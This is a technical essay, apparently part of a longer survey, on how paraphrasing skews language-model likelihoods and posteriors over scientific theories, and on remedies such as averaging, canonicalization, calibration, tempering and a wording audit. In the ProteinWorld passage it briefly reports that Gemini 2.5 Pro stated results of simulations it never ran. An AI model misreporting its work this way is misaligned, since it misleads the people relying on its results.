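Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested whether wording affects *autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematical statements into a formal language. They used problems from two benchmarks, one with the proof language Isabelle and one with Lean 4. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each paraphrased the statements and then translated both sets of paraphrases. These are the shares of translations that compiled on the first attempt:

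| Translator and language | Original statements | Paraphrased by GPT | Paraphrased by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Isabelle | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, Lean 4 | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean 4 | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

With ten attempts per statement, Claude's success rate in Isabelle was 57.8% on the original statements. Using Claude's own paraphrases raised it to 70.9%, while using GPT's lowered it to 53.3%.

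Some of these differences may not be due to wording alone. The models produced the paraphrases by translating the formal statements back into English, so the paraphrases may follow the formal version more closely than the originals do. Moore and Shah checked them with a sentence encoder, which rated them 62% to 78% similar to the originals. This is weak evidence of equivalence, because another encoder rates contradictory answers 91% similar. A statement can also compile but be the wrong translation. Both models are old, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

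A difference in compile rates alone would shift a posterior if each successful translation counted as a separate entry. Suppose two theories get the same number of attempts, but one compiles 47.2% of the time and the other 37.5%. The first starts with an advantage of 0.23 nats. Giving each theory a fixed prior, however many of its translations compile, removes this advantage.

### Averaging or a standard form?

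Research on symmetry compares two remedies, group averaging and canonicalization, for inputs that are exactly equivalent. A *group* is a set of reversible operations, such as rotations of an image, and in many tasks none of them changes the right answer. Group averaging takes the mean of a network's outputs across all the transformed versions of an input. Canonicalization uses one operation to put the input in a standard position.

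Dym and colleagues proved that for some groups of transformations, every canonicalization is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can make the standard form jump. Examples are reordering a set of points with two or more coordinates each, and rotating a large enough set of points.

They also give a simpler case, in which two numbers are equivalent if they differ by a whole number. The obvious standard form is the fractional part, which jumps from 0.999 to 0 as the number reaches 1. Every other choice also jumps somewhere. Suppose the standard form of x were a continuous function c(x). The difference between c(x) and x is always a whole number, so it can't change without jumping, and c(x) = x + k for some fixed k. But then c(x + 1) = c(x) + 1, although x and x + 1 are equivalent and should have the same standard form.

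Text doesn't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar jump can occur between nearly identical theories. If the standard form always names the more likely outcome, a theory with 51% heads becomes "heads 51% of the time", and one with 49% heads becomes "tails 51% of the time". If mentioning an outcome adds 0.4 nats, the predicted probability of heads drops from 0.61 under the first theory to 0.39 under the second. Always naming heads avoids the jump, so a smooth standard form does exist for the coin.

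*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the two methods generalize to new data. Its upper limit on the error depends on how many small regions it takes to cover all the inputs a network has to handle. The limit for a canonicalized network ranges from that of an averaged network up to that of a network that ignores the symmetry. It equals the lower value if the standard form keeps similar inputs close together, and can reach the higher value if the standard form has severe jumps.

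In their experiments, averaging was the most accurate:

| Task | Symmetry ignored | Canonicalization | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | 94.7% | 95.5% or 96.5%, depending on the method | 97.3% |
| 3D shapes with unknown signs | 72.9% | 74.2% | 76.0% |

Sverdlov and colleagues warn that their limits may be loose, so the actual errors need not follow the same order. They also cite findings that molecular models often do better when trained on randomized SMILES strings than on canonical ones. The chemistry results above seem to show the reverse, but o3-mini-high received those strings after its training was over.

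The same difference limits how far this theory applies to hypothesis scores. The theory concerns networks trained with the symmetry remedy in place, while people usually score hypotheses with an already trained language model. Paraphrases also don't form a mathematical group. Nobody can list them all, there is no natural way to weight them equally, and replacing a technical term with plain words may not be reversible. So the theory doesn't prove that averaging beats a standard form for text, though it supports the conclusion from the coin example that the choice of form matters.

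Dym and colleagues' own remedy may be more useful. They average over a few standard forms, with weights that change smoothly with the input. For n distinct points with d coordinates each, (n − 1)d forms are enough to avoid jumps, while an unweighted average needs all n! orderings. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) objects that each new problem typically needs its own construction and that the method often requires running the network many times.

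For the coin, two forms are enough, because averaging the log-odds of the "heads" and "tails" forms cancels their errors. Every paraphrase still gets the same score, but each theory takes two calls instead of one. Such forms are easy to find here because the source of the error is known.

### Subtracting a baseline

Baseline corrections keep the original wording and try to measure its effect separately. In logarithms, the correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021 for competition between wordings is

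log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | domain prompt)

The domain prompt is a short text that indicates what kind of answer to expect. For "The bar closed because it was 3am", it is the word "because". Holtzman and colleagues added it because the probability of an answer without any context varied wildly.

The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy and from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still applies the correction to three question sets, with "Answer:" as the domain prompt.

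The same idea gives a second way to compute a likelihood. Let h be a wording of a theory and D the data. A coherent model, one whose probabilities all come from a single joint distribution, can write the probability of both in two ways:

p(h, D) = p(h) p(D | h) = p(D) p(h | D)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(h | D) − log p(h) = log p(D | h) − log p(D)

The left side is how much the data raise the log-probability of the theory's wording, found by scoring that text with and without the data. The right side is the log-likelihood, found by scoring the data after the theory, minus log p(D). The log p(D) term is the same for every theory, so it cancels when we compare them.

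Here are the string probabilities from the first coin table, before and after the four flips. The third column assumes that p(D) is 0.08.

| Wording | Before the flips (per billion) | After the flips (per billion) | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin lands on heads 75% of the time. | 40 | 52.7 | 0.276 |
| Three flips in four come up heads. | 10 | 13.2 | 0.276 |
| The coin is fair. | 60 | 46.9 | −0.247 |

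The first two wordings differ by 1.39 nats both before and after the flips, so subtracting the baseline removes the difference. The gap between the two theories is 0.52 nats, the correct log-likelihood ratio.

Subtracting the baseline also removes the theory's prior, which then has to come from another source. Treating the corrected score as a log posterior in effect gives every theory the same prior.

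*MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) uses a similar score on real hypotheses. It ranks possible diagnoses by their average log-probability per token given a patient's report, minus α times the same average without the report. With total log-probabilities, α = 1 would rank diagnoses by likelihood and α = 0 would keep the whole string prior. Averaging per token makes the score also depend on the diagnosis's length in tokens. If a report raises the total log-probability of a four-token diagnosis and an eight-token diagnosis by 2 nats each, the first gains 0.5 nats per token and the second only 0.25.

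### When the two routes fail

Next-token training doesn't force a model to satisfy the identity, so the two routes can give different answers. The route through the theory's text also finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. A 20-token sentence at 3 nats per token has a log-probability of −60 nats. A 1% error in either term is 0.6 nats, which is more than the evidence in the four flips.

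The two prompts must also be identical except for the data. If the prompt with data ends in "Hypothesis:" and the baseline prompt ends in "Answer:", part of the difference between their scores comes from the template. That part may vary with the wording of the hypothesis, since some sentences look more like hypotheses than others.

Even a perfectly coherent model can give the wrong ratio. If its training texts often repeat words, coin flips that came up heads will raise the probability of a theory that contains "heads", and that theory will raise the probability of "heads" in the data. The two routes then give the same wrong number. The identity removes effects that depend only on the wording, but not those that depend on both the wording and the data.

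*PromptNCE* (2026) avoids computing the two large terms. It shows the model a list with one true label and several *distractors*, wrong options drawn at random from the prior, and asks which is the true one given x. If the model's probabilities are correct, each option's probability is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y), the ratio on the left side of the identity. A list of theories would have to state each one in some wording, so the model's choice could still depend on the phrasing. The method also needs a way to draw distractors from the prior.

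### Calibration against an empty input

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed *contextual calibration*, which measures how much a model favors each label in a fixed set when there is nothing to classify. *RBCorr* (2026) describes the method as replacing the input with "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, averaging the resulting label probabilities, and using the averages to adjust the probabilities for real inputs. The adjustment divides each label's probability by its average, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 to an empty question and 0.6 to a real one, and otherwise answers "no". Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 for "yes" and 0.4/0.3 for "no", so the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.39.

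For the coin, the labels are "heads" and "tails", and the theory takes the place of the input. Replacing the whole theory with "N/A" would reveal a general preference for "heads" but not the effect of mentioning heads in the theory. Replacing only the percentage, as in "The coin lands on heads N/A of the time", would capture both. In the example above, this baseline would have log-odds of 0.4, and subtracting them would restore the correct predictions of 75% and 62%. This works because the invented error adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the percentage.

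No such subtraction can recover information that the scores lack. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, with two labels, five calibration methods all compare the log-odds with a reference point and differ only in how they choose it, such as from an empty input, random words from the same field, or the average over a batch of questions. In nine of the paper's test conditions, the log-odds carried no information about the question, and in eight of these none of the methods restored a balanced mix of answers. Similarly, the small base models that Gupta and colleagues tested favored heads whatever bias the prompt stated. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 under every theory, calibration would only change it to 0.5 under every theory.

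*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends calibration to whole labels of several tokens, whereas earlier methods assumed single-token labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses biases that change with the examples in the prompt, where estimating a new baseline for every question takes a lot of computation. Scoring flips one after another raises the same difficulty, since the baseline for the fourth flip may depend on the first three.

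*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that calibration needs a finite set of labels, so it can't be used when the output is free text. Data written as a paragraph have this problem, because there is no list of alternatives to rescale over. Subtracting one empty-input baseline from every theory's log-likelihood wouldn't help, because it would shift all the scores by the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged.

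A correction that depends only on the wording may also leave most of the variation in place. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models with several phrasings of each prompt and split the variation in their results by source. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, and the share exceeded 70% on some tasks. A phrasing that helped with one example often hurt with another, so subtracting a constant for each phrasing would not remove this part.

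Sadrieh reduced the interaction through training instead. When a model learns from several phrasings at once, their updates can change the same parameter in opposite directions, which happened for 57% of parameters. Resolving these conflicts when combining the updates cut the variance on individual examples nearly in half for models with all parameters trained, with little loss of accuracy.

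## Are the remedies enough for inference over theories?

Averaging and standard forms are not enough on their own, because a score can be the same for every wording and still be wrong. The model described earlier, which gives heads a probability of 0.7 under every theory, is an extreme case, since neither paraphrasing nor data can change its posterior.

A usable posterior also needs correct likelihood ratios, agreement between different ways of computing the same probability, and errors that grow more slowly than the evidence. Checking agreement alone doesn't reveal the problem with the 0.7 model, because that model treats the data as independent of the theory, so both ways of computing the likelihood ratio give 1.

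A model that always answers 0.7 also passes a subtler check, the *martingale property*, so only a comparison with a known answer reveals the fault. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses this property, which requires a Bayesian's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions that could follow the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. If the biased-coin and fair-coin theories start out equally probable, the probability of heads is 0.625. It would rise to 0.65 after a head and fall to 0.583 after a tail, and 0.625 × 0.65 + 0.375 × 0.583 = 0.625. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this rule even on simple synthetic data.

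### Do models update as their own likelihoods require?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared two routes to the same update. In one item, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The model scores each name without the evidence, each name after the evidence, and the evidence after each name, always in a separate prompt. For two classes c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, this gives

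expected update = ln [p(x | c₁) / p(x | c₂)]

observed update = ln [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)] − ln [p(c₁) / p(c₂)]

The observed and expected updates should be equal under the two-route identity. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between them over the whole dataset. The gradient in the table is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, and should be 1. GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories, each with at least five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, which produced 6,460 cases.

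| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 63.7% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
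| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the parameter count. But the gradients show that the models' updates were only 0.30 to 0.48 times the size implied by their own likelihoods. If the likelihoods favor Austen by 2 nats, a model with a gradient of 0.45 shifts its log-odds by about 0.9 nats. Starting from even odds, its probability for Austen rises to 0.71 when it should reach 0.88.

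The slope could fall below 1 even if every posterior were right, because random errors in the likelihood scores would lower it. For the largest Qwen model, the slope was 0.482 and the correlation was 0.743. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the observed updates were 0.482 / 0.743, or 65%, as spread out as the expected ones. The rest of the shortfall comes from the imperfect correlation. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall, but it found smaller gradients where the evidence sentence was less probable, and improbable sentences may well have noisier scores.

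The design already removes the simplest wording effects, because subtracting the prior cancels each name's string probability and the evidence has the same wording for both names. Even so, in about a quarter of cases for the best models, the two routes disagreed about which name the evidence favored. Some errors also don't affect the coefficient. Because it is a correlation, halving every update would leave it unchanged.

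All these models were base models with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the gradients say little about current systems.

### Later tests

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the same coefficient to the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their games, the model repeatedly plays an opponent of one of two types, each of which chooses actions with fixed probabilities. The expected update therefore comes from the rules of the game, not the model, so this tests correctness as well as coherence. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs about the opponent and also read them from the internal activations with a linear probe.

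The probed beliefs followed Bayes' rule fairly well at first, but their coefficient, which started near 1 for Llama, fell below half its initial value by round 10. Later observations therefore counted for less than earlier ones, which makes the posterior depend on the order of the data. Suppose five observations favor one theory by 0.5 nats each and the next five favor its rival equally. The log-odds should return to zero. If the later five count only half as much, the log-odds end at 1.25 nats, a probability of 0.78 for the theory favored first.

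There is some evidence that models also make small updates when forecasting. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes EvolveCast, a study with 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. It reports that the models changed their forecasts too little after reading the news, although its main text doesn't compare the size of these changes with people's.

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models and included the rule most relevant to paraphrase, *extensionality*, which requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability. They also checked whether probabilities add up to 1 and whether a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one. For example, a film is at least as likely to get 90% or more from critics as 95% or more. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination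 of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

A model that sees its earlier answers can match them, so agreement within a chat doesn't show that the first answer was right. A long search over theories also needs many separate calls, and answers were often inconsistent across separate calls.

Filbry and colleagues got better results when they supplied the likelihoods. In their ProteinWorld test, a model has to work out which of eight classes an invented protein belongs to, using results from up to six experiments. The prompt states the prior and every relevant distribution. The models' posteriors were far from the exact ones without reasoning, but current open models came very close with it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run,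 but it became accurate once it could run Python code.

Modern models can therefore do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but with open-ended theories, nobody can put the correct p(D | T) in the prompt. Potash found a similar divide. The average gap between a model's direct and indirect answers was at most 0.055 nats in synthetic problems that stated every number, but in fact-checking problems described only in words, it reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. There is also no general rule for choosing between the two answers when they disagree. On the items with large gaps, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth for Gemini, while the indirect answer tended to be further for Haiku.

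### Computing the likelihood from predictions

Some recent systems score hypotheses without using the language model's token probabilities. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep ten hypotheses written in plain language, which they call particles. A language model reads a hypothesis and an input and writes a prediction. An ordinary formula turns the predictions into a likelihood. For classification, each right answer adds ln 0.95 to the log-likelihood and each wrong one adds ln 0.05, so a wrong answer lowers it by 2.94 nats more than a right one.

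To improve a particle, a second model call sees the current hypothesis and its errors on ten examples and writes a revised one. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts a move from θ to θ′ with probability

min(1, [p(D | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(D | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)])

where p(θ) is the prior and q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. Zhang and colleagues keep only the ratio of likelihoods on the ten examples, because they treat the model as a black box and can't compute the other terms. They draw the first particles from the model as samples from an implicit prior, but never score a hypothesis under it.

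This removes the penalty on long or unusual sentences. If each proposal were a fresh draw from the prior, the rule would be exact, since q(θ′ | θ) would equal p(θ′) and the prior and proposal terms would cancel. But the reviser has seen the current hypothesis and its errors, so the terms don't cancel, and the examples influence both which revisions are proposed and which are kept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only approximates the posterior. A theory the model tends to write, however it is worded, will still turn up more often.

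The system works well as a learner. In one task, it had to discover that the label of a four-number sequence depends on whether its digits have an even sum. A version that also reweights the particles reached 100% test accuracy in all three runs, compared with 87.2% for the method that keeps a single hypothesis. In a separate comparison, accepting every revision instead of applying the likelihood rule cut accuracy on this task from 97.2% to 75.0%.

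Zhang and colleagues did not reword the final hypotheses. Small shifts in the model's internal probabilities may leave its predictions unchanged, but a sentence's likelihood also depends on how well the model can apply it. "The sum of the digits is even" and "An even number of the digits are odd" state the same rule. If the model makes two extra mistakes in 40 examples with the second wording, that wording's log-likelihood falls by 5.9 nats, which lowers its odds by a factor of 361. More examples would widen the gap. Rewording may well leave the predictions intact, because the other surviving particles can outweigh a bad one, but it might change the weights. Running the rule as code would remove this source of error.

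### An explicit update in a forecasting agent

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web and keeps a written summary of the evidence together with a probability. After each search, a language model rewrites both. Murphy compared this informal update with an explicit one,

logit b_T = logit b₀ + α (λ₁ + … + λ_T)

where b₀ is the initial probability, b_T is the probability after T searches, λₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of the tth search result, and α is a factor that reduces the weight of the evidence.

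Asking the model directly for λₜ produced inflated values that often had the wrong sign. Murphy got better results by asking in two separate calls how typical the search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, each on a scale from 0 to 10. With ratings r₁ and r₀,

λₜ = ln [(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

which can never exceed 3.04 nats in either direction.

On 80 questions, the best value of α was between 0 and 0.35, depending on how much context the model saw. In one variant it was exactly 0, so any use of the ratings made the forecasts worse. The best explicit version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone and 0.088 for the informal update. Murphy chose α on the same questions, which makes the explicit method look better than it is.

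The ratings would probably change with rewording. If a new wording lowers r₀ from 1 to 0, λₜ rises by 1.10 nats, while lowering it from 9 to 8 adds only 0.11. Murphy did not test the effect of rewording. The small values of α would reduce the effect of such changes, but they reduce the effect of real evidence equally. LEAP, another system that *Hearsay or Fact?* describes, also has a model give a likelihood for each piece of evidence and combines the likelihoods with a fixed formula. This avoids mistakes in the arithmetic but not in the likelihoods.

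The informal update forecasts better, but its changes aren't reliable measures of evidence. On a question about whether a website would adopt the name "Gulf of America", one run's probability fell from 0.65 to 0.28, a change of 1.6 nats, without a new search result. The model had combined two doubts it already had. The final probabilities from five runs on that question had a standard deviation of 0.20. Murphy normally averages five runs, which is sensible for a forecast. But a forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, while many scientific theories get no such test for years.

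### Training for consistency

Training can target the model's inconsistency directly, but it also has to reward correct answers, because a model that always answers 50% is consistent too.

One option is to train a model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examined models trained this way, using linear probes to look for the program's beliefs in their activations. The correlation with the program's belief update reached 0.59, so the activations carried part of the information. The paper points out that wrong beliefs can lead to the same actions as right ones, so good choices don't show that the model's probabilities are correct. Sadrieh's training on several phrasings at once addresses the wording problem more directly.

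LawZero's Predictor is the most ambitious proposal. In LawZero's example, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05. The paraphrase "Rain will fall in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030" should also get 0.05. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, which rules out giving every statement the same probability.

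However, the definition of that posterior doesn't guarantee that equivalent statements get the same probability. Each paraphrase has its own variable, and no general rule in the probability space requires these variables to have the same value. A causal model can include an equation that links two of them, but this helps only if the data favor such models.

Causal models are programs, and each has its own variable. That variable can be true only if the program's equations hold, but the definition doesn't require it to be true whenever they hold. Two equivalent programs can both be true, but they aren't guaranteed to have equal probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that program equivalence "can be subtle" and "must be learned". A prior that favors short descriptions, as in the earlier Scientist AI proposal, could also penalize the longer of two equivalent programs.

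Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn from data which statements are equivalent. A statement's variable has to help explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and claims from many sources, and a variable with a meaning different from the statement's ordinary one would explain them less compactly. The argument is plausible, but they present it as an assumption to test. Their paper is theoretical and reports no results from a trained Predictor.

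Its accuracy guarantee is also weaker than invariance. With enough training, the Predictor should rarely be very confident when the true posterior doesn't justify it. For a tolerance of 0.1, an error counts only if the Predictor gives more than 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.1. Two paraphrases could get 0.9 and 0.3 without violating this condition. Errors also need to be rare only across the questions people actually ask, so the guarantee allows large errors on wordings that seldom come up.

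### Tempering the likelihood

The tempering that Miller and Dunson use for corrupted data can also allow for unreliable scores:

p_β(T | D) ∝ p(T) p(D | T)^β, with β between 0 and 1

For two theories, the log-odds are the prior log-odds plus β times the log-likelihood ratio. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. Murphy's α serves the same purpose.

Suppose two theories have equal priors and the data favor the first by 6 nats, but wording could move this figure by 2 nats either way:

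| Log-likelihood ratio | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |

Tempering reduces the range of the log-odds from 4 nats to 1.4. The range of probabilities gets wider, because the tempered posterior is no longer close to 1, where even large shifts in log-odds barely change the probability. If the scores are this unreliable, the tempered posterior represents the uncertainty better. But, as in the earlier example of a steady error, tempering can't correct a wrong ranking.

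The formula also leaves the prior at full strength, which is a problem if the prior is a string probability. At β = 0.35, offsetting the 2-nat shift from the earlier example would take 143 data points instead of 50. Tempering is therefore safer when the prior is assigned to the theory itself rather than to a sentence that states it.

The right β is hard to know, but a researcher can estimate it on problems with known likelihood ratios. If the true log-likelihood ratio rises by 0.4 nats on average for each one-nat rise in the score, β should be about 0.4. This value may not carry over to other prompts. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a related exponent to models' probabilities before and after evidence, and treats it as specific to how the model was asked, not as a fixed property of the model. If the same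 is true of β, changing the template would require a new estimate.

The particle system instead uses tempering to keep any one particle from dominating too early. It divides the log-likelihoods by 10 at the start and reduces the divisor to 1 by the end, so the final weights are not adjusted for errors in the likelihood.

### An audit for any posterior over theories

A researcher can measure the effect of wording on a finished posterior without knowing which theory is true:

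1. Write about ten wordings of every theory, some by people and some by models, and check that each one keeps the meaning. Write about five templates.
2. Fix one prior for each theory, so that extra wordings don't add weight.
3. Score the data under every combination of wording and template.
4. Pick a template and one wording per theory at random, compute the posterior, and repeat this 1,000 times.
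5. Report the median posterior odds between the leading theories, the full range, and the range that contains 90% of the results.

With 20 theories, the third step takes 1,000 scoring prompts if each prompt covers all the data. The fourth step only recombines those scores, so it needs no further model calls. If the method averages over paraphrases or uses a standard form, the audit should run the whole method from each starting wording, which takes more model calls. For stated probabilities, the researcher should also repeat some identical prompts to see how much of the spread is ordinary randomness.

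Here is a small invented case with two theories, three wordings of each and two templates. The entries are log-likelihoods in nats.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | −41.0, −42.1, −40.6 | −43.2, −42.6, −43.9 | 2.0 |
| Template 2 | −44.5, −45.9, −44.8 | −45.3, −46.2, −45.0 | 0.4 |

Each of the two templates allows nine pairings of wordings. Across all 18 combinations, A's advantage ranges from −0.9 to 3.3 nats. With equal priors, the odds for A range from 0.4 to 27, and its probability from 0.29 to 0.96. Someone who tried only the first template with the first wording of each theory would have reported odds of 9 to 1 for A.

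Adding a pair of theories with a known likelihood ratio, such as two coin biases compared on a fixed set of flips, catches faults that the range can't show. A model whose scores don't depend on the theory will have a range of zero in the audit but won't reproduce the known ratio.

The other is to repeat the audit on a quarter of the data. Suppose the standard deviation of the log-odds across wordings is 0.5 nats for 25 data points. If it is about 1 nat for 100 points, the errors are mostly independent and the evidence will outweigh them. If it is about 2 nats, the errors are steady, so collecting more data won't settle a ranking that changes with the wording.
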